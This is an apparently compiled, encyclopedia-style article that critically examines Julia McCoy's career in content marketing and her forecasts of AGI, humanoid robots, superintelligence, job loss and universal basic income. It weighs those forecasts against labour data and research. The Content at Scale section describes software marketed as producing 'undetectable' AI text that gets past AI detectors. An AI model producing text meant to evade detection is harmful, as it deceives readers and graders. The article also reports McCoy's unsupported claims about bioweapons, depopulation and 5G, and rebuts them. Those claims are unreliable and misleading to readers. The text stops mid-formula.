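# Julia McCoy's First Movers videos on imminent AGI and a post-labor economy

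## Julia McCoy's career and her move from human writing to AI writing

Julia McCoy is an American entrepreneur who spent ten years selling the work of human writers, then joined a company whose software wrote articles, and now runs a YouTube channel about artificial intelligence under her name. Since early 2025, its usual presenter has been "Dr. McCoy", an AI clone of her face and voice. The company behind the channel is First Movers, which she founded in 2024 and which sells AI training and custom AI systems to businesses.

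In February 2026, the podcast host Paul Povolni introduced McCoy in *Julia McCoy / Founder. Ai Leader. World's First 100K YouTube AI Clone* as having 250,000 subscribers and 2 million views a month. CreatorDB's channel statistics page, *@juliamccoy*, showed 301,000 subscribers by June 29, 2026, and seven or eight uploads a week. The podcast version of the channel, as listed in Rephonic's *Julia McCoy*, offers to prepare people for what could be "the greatest age of abundance in the history of humanity". In the notes to a February 2025 episode of that podcast, *Julia McCoy* (2025), she wrote that office work would end and humanoid robots and superintelligence would arrive between 2025 and 2027.

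Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. It has no agreed test, so people can accept the same facts about a system and still dispute whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

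In a post-labor economy, machines do most work and most people do not live on wages. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, is one proposal for replacing wages. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision. In her conversation with Povolni, McCoy gave the example of a program that opens a person's inbox, answers the mail and books a plane ticket.

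### Express Writers

McCoy founded her agency, Express Writers, in 2011 at 19, with her last $75, according to DigitalMarketer's instructor profile *Julia McCoy*. The agency wrote blog posts and web pages for businesses, mostly for search engine optimization (SEO), which meant building the text around phrases people type into Google so that the page would rank near the top of the results. From 2014, customers could order and pay for a piece of writing through an online cart, and a human writer would then write it. McCoy says competitors copied the idea.

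Descriptions of the agency's size vary widely. When McCoy announced its sale on September 29, 2021, in *Farewell but Not Goodbye* (2021), she wrote of "$5M in sales" and more than 5,000 clients. The DigitalMarketer profile says she grew the agency "to $5M", which seems to mean a yearly figure or a valuation. She told Povolni that sales were a little over $1 million a year, and the notes to a Content & Conversation podcast interview from about the start of 2021 describe growth from $75 to $1 million.

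The $5 million and $1 million figures are consistent if the first is the total for the whole decade and the second is the yearly rate near the end. McCoy has said that the agency took seven years to reach a million a year. That puts the milestone at about 2018, some three years before the sale, so a ten-year total of about $5 million would be expected. First Movers also advertises a "7-figure exit", meaning the price of the sale, but McCoy gave no price in the farewell letter. The 100 people mentioned in most of her biographies probably include freelance writers, since she called the team "lean and small" in the letter.

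### What she wrote about AI before the sale

McCoy had been reviewing writing software for years before she worked for a company that made it. In *How much will the evolving landscape of AI impact content creation?* (2017), she reported that the Associated Press was using a program to write 3,700 short stories on company earnings every quarter, 12 times its earlier output. She then tried a cheaper tool, Articoolo, and presented the result to readers of the Content Marketing Institute, a trade publisher, as "a terrible AI example". Her low opinion was fair at the time, because the better programs filled templates with data according to rules that people had written, and the cheap ones produced gibberish.

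The institute's founder, Joe Pulizzi, whom McCoy regarded as a mentor, thought she was wrong about where this was going. She quoted his prediction a year later in Search Engine Journal's *The Future of SEO & Content*: software would generate most content within ten years, and within twenty people would wonder why they had ever spent so much time on it. McCoy's reply was that replacing human writers "could take hundreds of years". (In 2026 she remembered Pulizzi's deadline as 2020. The version she printed in 2018 ran to about 2028.)

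McCoy had reason to reconsider in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. In *What Is GPT-3 and Will It Take Over Our Writing Jobs?* (2020), she explained how the model worked and admitted that its output was far better than anything she had seen in 2017, but still told writers with any skill that "AI is not coming to take away your job". She argued that news reports could be automated because they were facts put into a fixed structure, whereas marketing copy needed creativity, emotion and a sense of context. In her view, the only writers at risk were those still producing the keyword-stuffed filler of 2008. She had a commercial interest in this conclusion, as the article ended with a link to her agency's shop and an invitation to hire "real humans".

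By early 2021, McCoy's writers were using HyperWrite, a GPT-3 tool, for outlines. In *AI & GPT-3 in Content Creation*, an undated op-ed from the Express Writers period, she follows her own introduction with a short passage, then reveals that a machine wrote it. She credits HyperWrite with cutting production time by nearly half and concludes that AI is "not likely to ever fully replace" content writers. The op-ed does not address the possibility that a tool that saves this much time can reduce the work available to writers without fully replacing any of them. In her farewell letter of September 2021, McCoy again mentioned Pulizzi's prediction and wrote that she did not see it happening, because clients expected too much research, style and "humanness" for a bot to keep up.

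### Did she sell because she saw AI coming?

Her later biographies give a different account. The one accompanying Povolni's interview says she sold the agency "because she saw the disruption coming". First Movers' *Why Julia McCoy is the Go-To Speaker for AI Keynotes & Talks* says she left knowing that GPT would bring about "the automation of all content". On the sales page for First Movers' training program, she recalls her former competitors panicking after ChatGPT over "a shift I had predicted a year earlier".

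McCoy's spoken account is more modest. She told Povolni that in 2021 she was still publicly dismissing AI writing while she felt instinctively that she should sell. The introduction he had just read out credits her with predicting the disruption "years before it happened", and she mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written it.

Nobody can verify that McCoy had this gut feeling, and her farewell letter is only weak evidence that she didn't. She was writing to the agency's clients and introducing its new owners, Adam and Alicia Oakley, so she had good reason to keep any doubts about the product to herself. The letter does conflict with the interview about how much work the agency took. In the 2026 interview, she described an agency so efficient that it made a million a year with almost no effort from her. But in the 2021 letter, she wrote that she hadn't had one properly offline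 day in ten years and had been filling gaps at weekends. She said she was leaving to rest, teach and write a trilogy of novels.

Her conduct after the sale is stronger evidence of whether she predicted AI's effect on the trade. She moved to Content Hacker, her training and coaching business for content marketers, and no longer had an agency to protect, though she still sold writing lessons. Qwoted's *Julia McCoy*, a profile for journalists, says people knew her as the "anti-AI writer" for much of 2022. When ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, she tried it on an SEO article, thought the result was garbage and, by her own account, opposed it for six months. The biography in one of her newsletters, *the M.O.V.E.R.S. mentality*, reads "In 2023, I discovered AI". If she had sold because she expected language models to take over the trade, she would probably not have spent the next year arguing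 against them. The evidence supports a well-timed sale, possibly on a hunch, but not a prediction.

Express Writers now tells visitors that many clients no longer need human writers for quick tasks because of generative AI, so it moved into planning and managing content. But it still sells "human-crafted" writing, and Adam Oakley still owned it in July 2026. So far, its history seems closer to what McCoy described in her 2020 article, with routine work at risk and skilled work safe, than to the automation of all content.

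### Content at Scale

Sources differ by a few months on when McCoy changed her mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so six months of opposition would have lasted until about the end of May 2023. McCoy told Povolni that she found Content at Scale only after those six months, but Ragan's *Julia McCoy*, a speaker biography from her time at the company, dates the discovery to January 2023, after she had reviewed more than ten AI tools and questioned their founders.

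January is more likely, since the biography is much closer in time to the events. The deal database entry *BrandWell Acquires Content Hacker* (PrivSource, 2023) also dates the company's purchase of her training business to January 1, 2023, though a New Year's Day date may be only a placeholder. Another database entry, Mergr's *Content Hacker*, gives August 27, 2024, but it may confuse this purchase with that of a different firm, Content Pace, which the company announced that day. The stories can also be reconciled, since McCoy's complaint was that ChatGPT wrote poor long articles, and she could go on making it while promoting a product that promised good ones.

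According to the Qwoted profile, she got the job by writing the founder a marketing plan over a weekend. She started as vice president of marketing and soon became president. Justin McGill founded Content at Scale, began building the software in the summer of 2021 and launched a test version in September 2022, though some pages, including CreatorDB's, wrongly list her as the founder.

McGill described the product to Ryan Weber in *Justin McGill on AI Writing*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Customers could upload up to a hundred keywords at a time. For each keyword, the software crawled the top-ranked pages on Google and picked out the phrases and common questions an article should cover. It then ran the job through several language models, including GPT-3, and returned a post of at least 2,600 words with a table of contents, key takeaways and a question-and-answer section. A hundred posts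 took about 15 minutes. One customer had told McGill that an article used to cost $380 and take five or six hours, but now cost $13 and took 13 minutes.

The other selling point was that the text was "undetectable". AI detectors look for prose in which nearly every word is the statistically most likely choice, and McGill said the extra layers of models helped the company's articles get past them. Marketers cared because they feared Google would rank recognizable AI text lower. The company also offered a free detector, and McGill told Weber that a professor had used it to fail a student.

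By then McCoy was enthusiastic about AI writing. In an interview with Majestic (2023), a search-data company, she said that her agency used to write 10 million words a year and that she was now "in the mix of" more than 40 million AI words a month. She still thought a person should edit the text before it was published. In her editing routine, CRAFT, the editor cut padding, checked that the keywords read naturally, added images, verified the facts and worked in some personal experience. This took 30 to 40 minutes for routine search articles. She expected software to take over every step except adding personal experience.

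McCoy's opinion of AI prose changed in 2023, but her message to writers about their jobs stayed reassuring for longer. Content at Scale's *AI and the Future of Work*, a guest post that carries her biography, advised writers to become editors of AI text and told those who were scared that AI might steal their jobs, "Don't be." The company's website meanwhile promised customers that they would no longer need to hire a team of writers, as Weber pointed out to his listeners.

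McCoy left in 2024 after falling out with McGill over the product's direction. She told Povolni that a chain of models had been worth paying for when no single model could write a decent long article. Once Claude could do it from one prompt for about $20 a month, she saw no reason to pay $200 for the chain, and she thought a small company would never outbuild the developers of the models. She says she warned of this at the time. If so, the warning was not public. The company, by then renamed BrandWell, still listed her as president and press contact in its August 2024 press release about Content Pace (BrandWell, 2024).

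McCoy went too far in 2026 when she said of Content at Scale, now called BrandWell, "They're nowhere now." MarTech Series' *Content at Scale is Now BrandWell* says the company kept its article writer, which still draws on several language models, and added tools for shorter marketing copy and for link building. ColdIQ's *BrandWell (formerly Content at Scale) Review* lists prices from $249 a month. How many customers pay that is unclear, and the price gap McCoy complained about has certainly not closed. According to Elite Content Marketer, teams with strict style guidelines report that editing the drafts takes more effort than the drafts save.

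### First Movers

McCoy launched First Movers in about November 2024, three months or so after that press release. The business follows from her quarrel with McGill. It teaches customers to use Claude, ChatGPT and similar products, or connects those products to their businesses for a fee. Because it has no writing model of its own, a better model from Anthropic or OpenAI gives it something new to teach rather than a new competitor. More than 1,597 people were on the waiting list for the training program by the time it opened, according to her newsletter. McCoy called herself chief executive of First Movers, but the company's website now gives that title to her husband, Josh McCoy, who had been chief technology officer at Express Writers.

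## Her forecasts of AGI, humanoid robots and superintelligence

McCoy built First Movers on the expectation that other companies' models would keep improving, and early in 2025 she told her audience how quickly she expected this to happen. In her fullest timetable, in the podcast notes dated February 23, 2025, she predicted that AI agents would take over office work that year (her "automation cliff"), humanoid robots would follow in 2026, and superintelligence would arrive in 2027. She cited unidentified "insider leaks" and a three-step technical argument.

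The notes describe her videos rather than transcribe them, so she may have been more careful on screen. The podcast also seems to have run about a month behind YouTube, because in the notes dated March 8 she treats products that OpenAI launched on February 2 as that week's news.

### When would AGI arrive?

McCoy's dates for AGI are less clear than the timetable suggests, partly because she mixed her own claims with questions and other people's forecasts. She made these statements in her February and March notes and in a newsletter from about the end of 2025, *OpenAI just gave us the AGI date*:

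| Date | Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2025 | AGI has arrived, and OpenAI's unreleased GPT-5 "already exceeds human benchmarks" | Flat claim |
| February 25, 2025 | "AGI is already here" | Quotation with no speaker named |
| February 25, 2025 | Experts expect AGI by 2027 or sooner | Other people's forecast |
| March 8, 2025 | "AGI by 2025?" | Question |
| March 8, 2025 | AGI is months away, not decades | Flat claim |
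| About the end of 2025 | AGI will come in March 2028 | Her reading of an OpenAI goal |

The last date comes from a livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of AI "research interns" by September 2026 and fully automated AI research by March 2028. McCoy's headline presented the second goal as the arrival of AGI, which OpenAI had not predicted for that date.

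These statements conflict if AGI means the same thing in each. If AGI existed in February 2025, it was not still months away in March or more than two years away at the end of the year. The 2028 date is also later than the year she had given for superintelligence, so AI would far exceed the best humans before it matched ordinary ones. McCoy did not define AGI in any of the statements, and they are compatible only if it means a high test score in the first, an assistant that can write an expert's report in the March notes, and a machine that can run AI research in the newsletter.

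OpenAI's Sam Altman shared her optimism, writing in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. eWeek had responded to his earlier talk of AGI in 2025 with *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, which concluded that AGI might not come even in ten years. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers considered such forecasts marketing spin. The best-known people forecasting AGI within a few years ran the companies trying to build it, which McCoy left out when she used the phrase "experts now predict".

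OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from July 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, said that the model was exactly on the existing trend in capabilities, though the public thought it was a flop. GPT-5 may well have beaten people on particular tests, as earlier models had, but that would not mean it could do roughly any intellectual task. In October 2025, users still found AI agents too unreliable for real work, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought they needed another decade.

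McCoy told Povolni that her channel deliberately never reports anything first, because she wants to see "what happens when the dust settles". But she announced AGI based on a model that the public could not yet try.

By the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI were saying much the same as she had. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), Achiam, the company's chief futurist, thought it possible that society had entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. A July headline read *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Fortune, 2026). These statements do not vindicate what McCoy wrote in February 2025, because they came about a year and a half later, after large improvements in the models. People at OpenAI also use these terms loosely. A month before that headline, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that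 Altman still put this in the future.

McCoy's own term in the March notes was "the vertical asymptote", meaning that breakthroughs now came days apart instead of years. In mathematics, a curve with a vertical asymptote rises without limit as it approaches a fixed point, here a date. Steady doubling never does this, however fast it is. The doublings have to speed up. If the first takes 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months. Nothing real can double infinitely often, but the example shows that McCoy's forecast requires AI to speed up AI research, and each generation to do so more than the last.

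### Scaling laws, answering time and distillation

Her three-step argument is about how that could happen. The first step is scaling laws, which researchers found by training language models of many sizes and comparing their errors. The errors follow a power law:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and L is the model's average error in predicting the next word. L₀ is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the error above L₀ by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving that error would take about a million times the computation.

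Small cuts in error can still matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. Wiblin thinks something like this explains why coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 won over tens of thousands of programmers, including Karpathy. But a scaling law predicts only the average error. It doesn't show how low the error must be for superintelligence, so McCoy could not have got the year 2027 from it.

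Her second step is "inference time" compute, meaning the computation a model uses to produce an answer. With more of it, a model can reason longer or make several attempts and keep the best one. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of solving it at least once. The user has to pay for all 20 and needs some way to recognize the right answer.

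Extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, for tasks that a model completes about half the time overall. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

McCoy describes the third step, distillation, as "how AIs teach smarter successors", but distillation alone does not make the successor smarter. Developers record a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and train a student model to reproduce them. The student scores best by copying the teacher exactly, mistakes included. Training can average out some of the teacher's random mistakes, so a student occasionally does slightly better than its teacher, but the student has no way to learn where the teacher is consistently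 wrong. Developers mostly use distillation to make a smaller, cheaper model that is nearly as good.

A student can overtake its teacher if developers add search. They let the teacher try each problem 20 times, check the attempts automatically, and train the student only on the solutions that pass. The student learns to solve problems on its first try that the teacher solved one time in ten. Developers then give the student 20 tries at harder problems and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. It searched ahead for a better move than its first guess, then trained itself to guess that move.

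McCoy came closer to this explanation in her March 13 notes. She attributed progress in coding to test-time compute (another name for her second step), models that teach themselves, and "verifiable rewards", which are training signals from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. She compared the result to AlphaGo.

The feedback loop in her 2027 forecast is possible, but it depends on automatic checking of the AI's work. A computer can test a program or a proof, but it can't quickly grade a business plan or a choice of research direction. Wiblin says automatic feedback seems to be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest, and that the messier parts of AI research could lag behind coding by many years. For superintelligence to follow, either the loop has to work on those parts too, or skill at checkable tasks has to carry over to them. McCoy's notes contain no argument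 for either.

### Programming contests

In the March 13 notes, McCoy passed on Altman's forecast that an OpenAI model would be the world's top competitive programmer by the end of 2025. The company's models had gone from about the millionth-best in the world to the top 50.

This turned out to be roughly right. In July 2025, OpenAI's entry finished second to a human programmer in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in which programmers look for the best solution to one very hard problem. In September, OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11.

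McCoy went further in her notes, writing that AI coders "could surpass all humans by 2025". Contest problems are short, precisely stated and easy to check, so they suit the training loop unusually well. The October 2025 complaints about unreliable coding agents came after the contest victory.

### Humanoid robots

For 2026, McCoy forecast the "rise of the robots", including "$2,000 utility bots". The robots did go on sale, but TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* put the price of a home humanoid at $20,000 and quoted a prediction that they would enter homes only "at very limited scales". McCoy may have meant simpler machines than humanoids, which would make the price easier to reach but the forecast less impressive.

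In early 2026 she told Povolni that robots from Figure, a Californian company, were "installing all the car parts" at BMW, and that Figure was shipping 100,000 robots to BMW that week. The companies' own numbers are far smaller. According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), the trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used two robots.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot worked for over 1,250 hours during its 11 months at BMW. It handled upwards of 90,000 parts, and the plant built more than 30,000 cars with its help, so it loaded about three parts per car. Figure then began retiring the model. BMW Group says it plans to use the newer Figure 03 next for one logistics job, sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

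BMW's other humanoid project is also small. BMW Group (2026) announced on February 27, around the time of the interview, that it would start a pilot in Leipzig that summer with AEON, a wheeled robot. Particle.news' *BMW to Pilot Hexagon AEON Humanoid Robots at Leipzig Plant This Year* gives the number of robots as two.

The number 100,000 probably came from Figure's long-term target. *The First Humanoid Robots Just Started Work at BMW*, a newsletter by AI Career Whisperer, reported that the company was aiming for 100,000 robots over four years, for all its customers. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had exaggerated the BMW partnership before McCoy did. He said in February 2025 that a "fleet" of robots was doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was picking up and placing parts.

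McCoy also postponed the date in the interview. She now expected many more robots in factories in 2027, and thought that passing one in the street might seem normal in "a couple of years".

### Superintelligence in 2027

McCoy's most ambitious forecast still has a year left, and it looks more credible than when she made it. One reason is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmark tests. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, and was still rising at the faster rate in July 2026. He adds that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

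AI is also helping to build its successors, and her forecast depends on this kind of feedback. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and is a key contributor to its own improvement. Scaling is expensive, but sales can pay for some of the research and training. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026.

But coding is only one part of AI research, and Wiblin points out that it takes less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous would only double the project's speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

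AI models have improved very quickly at coding. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that this length was doubling every four months. If the trend continued to the end of 2027, they would handle tasks that would take a person roughly seven to fourteen working weeks. But METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and bases that length on how long the tasks take people who are new to the code. Wiblin thinks someone familiar with the code might do some tasks in a tenth of the time.

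AI performed less well on messier work. Wiblin describes experiments in which models ran simulated vending machines, organized live events, and managed a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. As of July 2026, they still struggled to run a business. He lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A superintelligence would have to be far better than people at both kinds of work.

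Altman predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, a later date than McCoy's, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the heads of rival companies expected it sooner than Altman did. Superintelligence by the end of 2027 is possible, but models struggled with messy work in mid-2026, which is a good reason not to count on it.

### "Not really an AGI utopian anymore"

In about February 2026, McCoy told Povolni that she was "not really an AGI utopian anymore" and that most of her YouTube viewers didn't know this yet. Two years earlier, she had believed that AI would free people from their desks and had pictured the future as a "golden utopia". She now thought people should ask whether AI could one day be dangerous to humanity.

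Some of her reasons have little to do with how AI behaves. She said that COVID was a bioweapon, that the people behind AI believe in depopulation, and that 5G networks and data centers emit electromagnetic fields that threaten health. There is no evidence of a depopulation plan, and research has not established that 5G signals within safety limits harm people.

She worried that AI itself might become conscious and self-aware, and that people would then be working closely with "an entity that could actually harm you". She advised listeners to learn to use AI now, build up their finances as much as they could, and then, she hoped, "exit".

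An agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do serious damage by pursuing a badly specified goal even if it isn't conscious, so consciousness is not the main issue. Giving up AI tools would protect a person from such an agent, but not from the superintelligence in McCoy's 2027 forecast, which she had said no corporation could control.

Alignment research addresses this danger by trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. McCoy did not mention it to Povolni, but in her newsletter about OpenAI's 2028 goal she promised to explain what "chain of thought faithfulness" reveals about alignment. The term refers to whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer.

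She pays more attention to policy, mostly as news. In February and March 2025 she covered OpenAI's economic proposals for the United States, a Senate bill aimed at Chinese AI, and government surveillance. One episode was about whether "decentralized AGI" could keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The AGI would be run through decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members vote on decisions using software on a blockchain. That might give more people a say in what an AGI is told to do, but it would not ensure that the AGI follows their instructions.

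## Her claims about job loss, basic income and a post-labor economy

McCoy set earlier deadlines for job losses than for superintelligence, and most of them have passed. On February 23, she wrote in *AI, AGI & The Future of Work* (2025), the notes to her podcast, that an "automation cliff" would come in 2025, when administrative jobs would face "overnight extinction". Two days later, she wrote that all administrative jobs could vanish by 2026. On March 7, she again gave 2025 as the date and added human resources, where she thought 100% of jobs could disappear.

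Other entries from the same weeks were much milder. On February 20, she expected 40–80% of jobs to "transform" and called creativity, empathy and strategy irreplaceable. A job can transform without anyone losing it, so almost any outcome would fit this forecast. The next day she covered Salesforce's plan to stop hiring software engineers in 2025, which its chief executive, Marc Benioff, attributed to a 30% productivity gain from AI. This example is more concrete, but Salesforce sells AI agents and benefits from stories about how much work they do.

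### "40 years ahead of schedule"

McCoy also wrote on March 7 that all human work could vanish by 2100, "but we're accelerating 40 years ahead of schedule". The notes give no source. The numbers resemble those in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 48 years sooner than the 2164 date from a similar survey a year earlier.

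If McCoy was relying on this survey, she misread it. The 40-year shift came from researchers changing their guesses, not from measurements of automation's progress. The 2116 date already includes that change, so subtracting another 40 years would count it twice. Grace and colleagues also asked only what machines would be able to do, not when employers would use them.

The answers also depended too heavily on the wording to serve as a schedule. When the question was about every task instead of every occupation, the date was 2047, almost 70 years sooner, though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

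### Office jobs after the deadline

By about February 2026, McCoy had conceded that she was wrong about administrative work. She told Povolni that she had expected most of these jobs to disappear in 2025 "and that's not happened".

US labor figures are consistent with her concession. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants had fallen to 2.1 million over twenty years, most of them before ChatGPT's release, while the workforce as a whole grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue, except among medical secretaries, whose numbers it expects to grow 4% by 2034. Unemployment among office and administrative support workers overall rose from 3.6% in June 2025 to 4% in June 2026, still below the rate for all workers. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the figures can't show whether it did.

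HR has not disappeared either. The bureau counts HR specialists separately from office support staff and expects their number to grow faster than the average for all occupations through 2034.

The best evidence in McCoy's favor concerns young workers, though it shows a decline in their employment that is far short of jobs disappearing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records from millions of US workers. After accounting for company-wide downturns, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, which suggests that employers were hiring fewer beginners rather than replacing existing staff.

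An April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and their team tests the idea of a cliff more directly. According to MIT FutureTech's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), they examined thousands of real-world tasks from across the US economy and found that AI had improved at them steadily, without sudden jumps that would catch workers off guard.

The MIT team measured what AI can do, and steady progress there can still lead to sudden job losses. Suppose employers won't let a system work alone until it gets 95% of cases right. Improving from 85% to 94% would replace nobody, but reaching 95% could replace many people at once. The study is good news mainly because workers and governments could see such a threshold coming.

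### Is slow adoption to blame?

McCoy blamed the failed forecast on people, telling Povolni that the problem "will always be human adaption", probably for decades. She cited a McKinsey finding that only 1–8% of businesses were mature users of AI. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, offers her some support in Lichtenberg (2026), *Wharton’s great contrarian says AI isn’t an easy excuse to cut jobs*, where he stresses "just how much work is involved in doing it".

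But slow customers are only part of the explanation, because the agents themselves were still too unreliable in late 2025.

Automating a task is also different from automating a job, as Google's James Manyika points out in the interview series that includes Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Suppose ten assistants each spend 30% of their time on scheduling, and software takes over all of it. The employer could manage with seven assistants, or keep all ten and give them other work. The outcome depends on how much other work there is, not just on what the software can do.

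McCoy's next forecast applies to marketing the same reasoning that had just failed for administrative work in 2025. She expects many marketing jobs to disappear or become "AI assisted", because no employer will pay a full-time salary for what a $20-a-month tool can do. But her own company went from one video producer to five, and she told Povolni that it had created jobs "because of AI".

### A day in 2030

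In *Will UBI Solve AI Job Disruption?* (July 2024), McCoy wrote that within a decade the economy would be able to produce enough without human labor, and urged viewers to consider universal basic income (UBI) despite its stigma. She also forecast that the United States would very likely have UBI by 2035, as the newsletter writer Dylan Curious reported in *Julia McCoy Podcast*.

In March 2025, McCoy divided the transition into three phases between 2024 and 2035. She predicted that AI would replace what she called "forgivable jobs" by 2025 and that the process would end with universal basic income and shared ownership of the machines. For the years in between, she suggested four-day weeks, small investments, community ownership and several sources of income. She admitted that the transition "terrifies me too".

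McCoy's most detailed picture of a post-labor economy, which she wrote with an AI, describes a day in 2030 in the life of a woman called Sarah. Sarah receives UBI and part-owns automated systems such as vertical farms, renewable energy plants and AI platforms. She learns from AI tutors, goes to mixed-reality concerts and exchanges skills with her neighbors. In this scenario, AI makes the medical predictions but patients still have human doctors, and inequality persists.

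If office jobs had vanished in 2025, Sarah would have waited five years for her basic income, and McCoy's other date could have meant a ten-year wait for the country. Several sources of income would help some people during that wait, but millions of workers who lost their wages at once would compete for the same side jobs and have less to spend on one another's services.

McCoy's answer to the loss of purpose is voluntary community work, which she thinks people would find more satisfying than compulsory jobs. She wrote that losing their jobs might let people stop being "human doings". This is easier to believe of Sarah, who has an income and interesting neighbors, than of someone who loses both a salary and colleagues.

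The shared ownership in Sarah's world resembles universal basic capital. Epoch AI, a research group, uses this term for a policy in which the government gives people assets, such as shares in AI companies, and they live off the dividends. These assets are usually harder for a government to take away than a basic income, which it can cut in its next budget. But poor people may sell their shares early, so the government might have to restrict sales. McCoy also wanted to use a blockchain to record ownership and payments, which could make the accounts easier to inspect but wouldn't provide any money.

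### When would wages collapse?

A post-labor economy requires wages to collapse across the economy, not just certain jobs to disappear. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied when this would happen. Better technology and more machines raise wages by making each worker more productive, while automation pushes them down. If software can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, a bookkeeper will struggle to charge much more for the same work.

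In a simulation by Korinek and his colleague Donghyun Suh, wages rise until machines do about 80% of all tasks, and then plummet. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, but some arithmetic helps explain the reversal. If a share *a* of tasks is automated and everyone moves to the remaining ones, the number of workers per remaining task grows by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − a)

The factor is two at 50% automation, five at 80%, and twenty at 95%. At first, cheap machines make the remaining human work so much more valuable that wages rise despite the crowding. Near full automation, too many people compete for too few tasks.

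McCoy's automation cliff would not have been enough to cause this. Korinek puts purely cognitive work at 10–20% of the economy, and most other work has a physical part. Even if AI agents took over all purely cognitive work, the automated share of the economy would be far below the 80% in his simulation. Her post-labor economy therefore depends on robots, which are well behind her schedule.

Korinek also warns against relying on job counts, because people who need an income will accept lower pay when demand for their labor falls. In the longer run, the number of jobs may hardly change while wages drop. Healthy employment figures refute McCoy's claim that the jobs would be gone by 2025, but they don't rule out a slower move toward her post-labor economy.

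Economists disagree about how likely that is. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that she doesn't expect a class of permanently idle Americans, though she still wants a better safety net. Nouriel Roubini, known for gloomy forecasts, expects UBI or "some form of socialism", as Ma reported in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (2026). McCoy is therefore not alone in expecting UBI, though her dates for the job losses were eccentric.

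### Trump's fund and the cost of a basic income

McCoy thought a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could pay for UBI. On March 7, 2025, she wrote that President Trump had signed an order to create one and called it "the first domino to fall". The order, dated February 3, gave the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to submit a plan, but it did not create a fund or provide any money.

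Little had come of it by July 2026, according to Patrick Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years. He wrote in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that the administration had instead made 30 deals worth $27 billion, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. The income goes to the government, and no rule directs it to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

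McCoy cited Norway and Alaska as models. Norway's fund, which she valued at $1.7 trillion, supports the government's budget and doesn't pay residents directly. Alaska's Permanent Fund has collected surplus oil revenue since 1976, now holds $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026, which is not enough to live on.

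A national fund would have to be enormous to do even that much:

Size of fund = yearly payment per person × population ÷ payout rate

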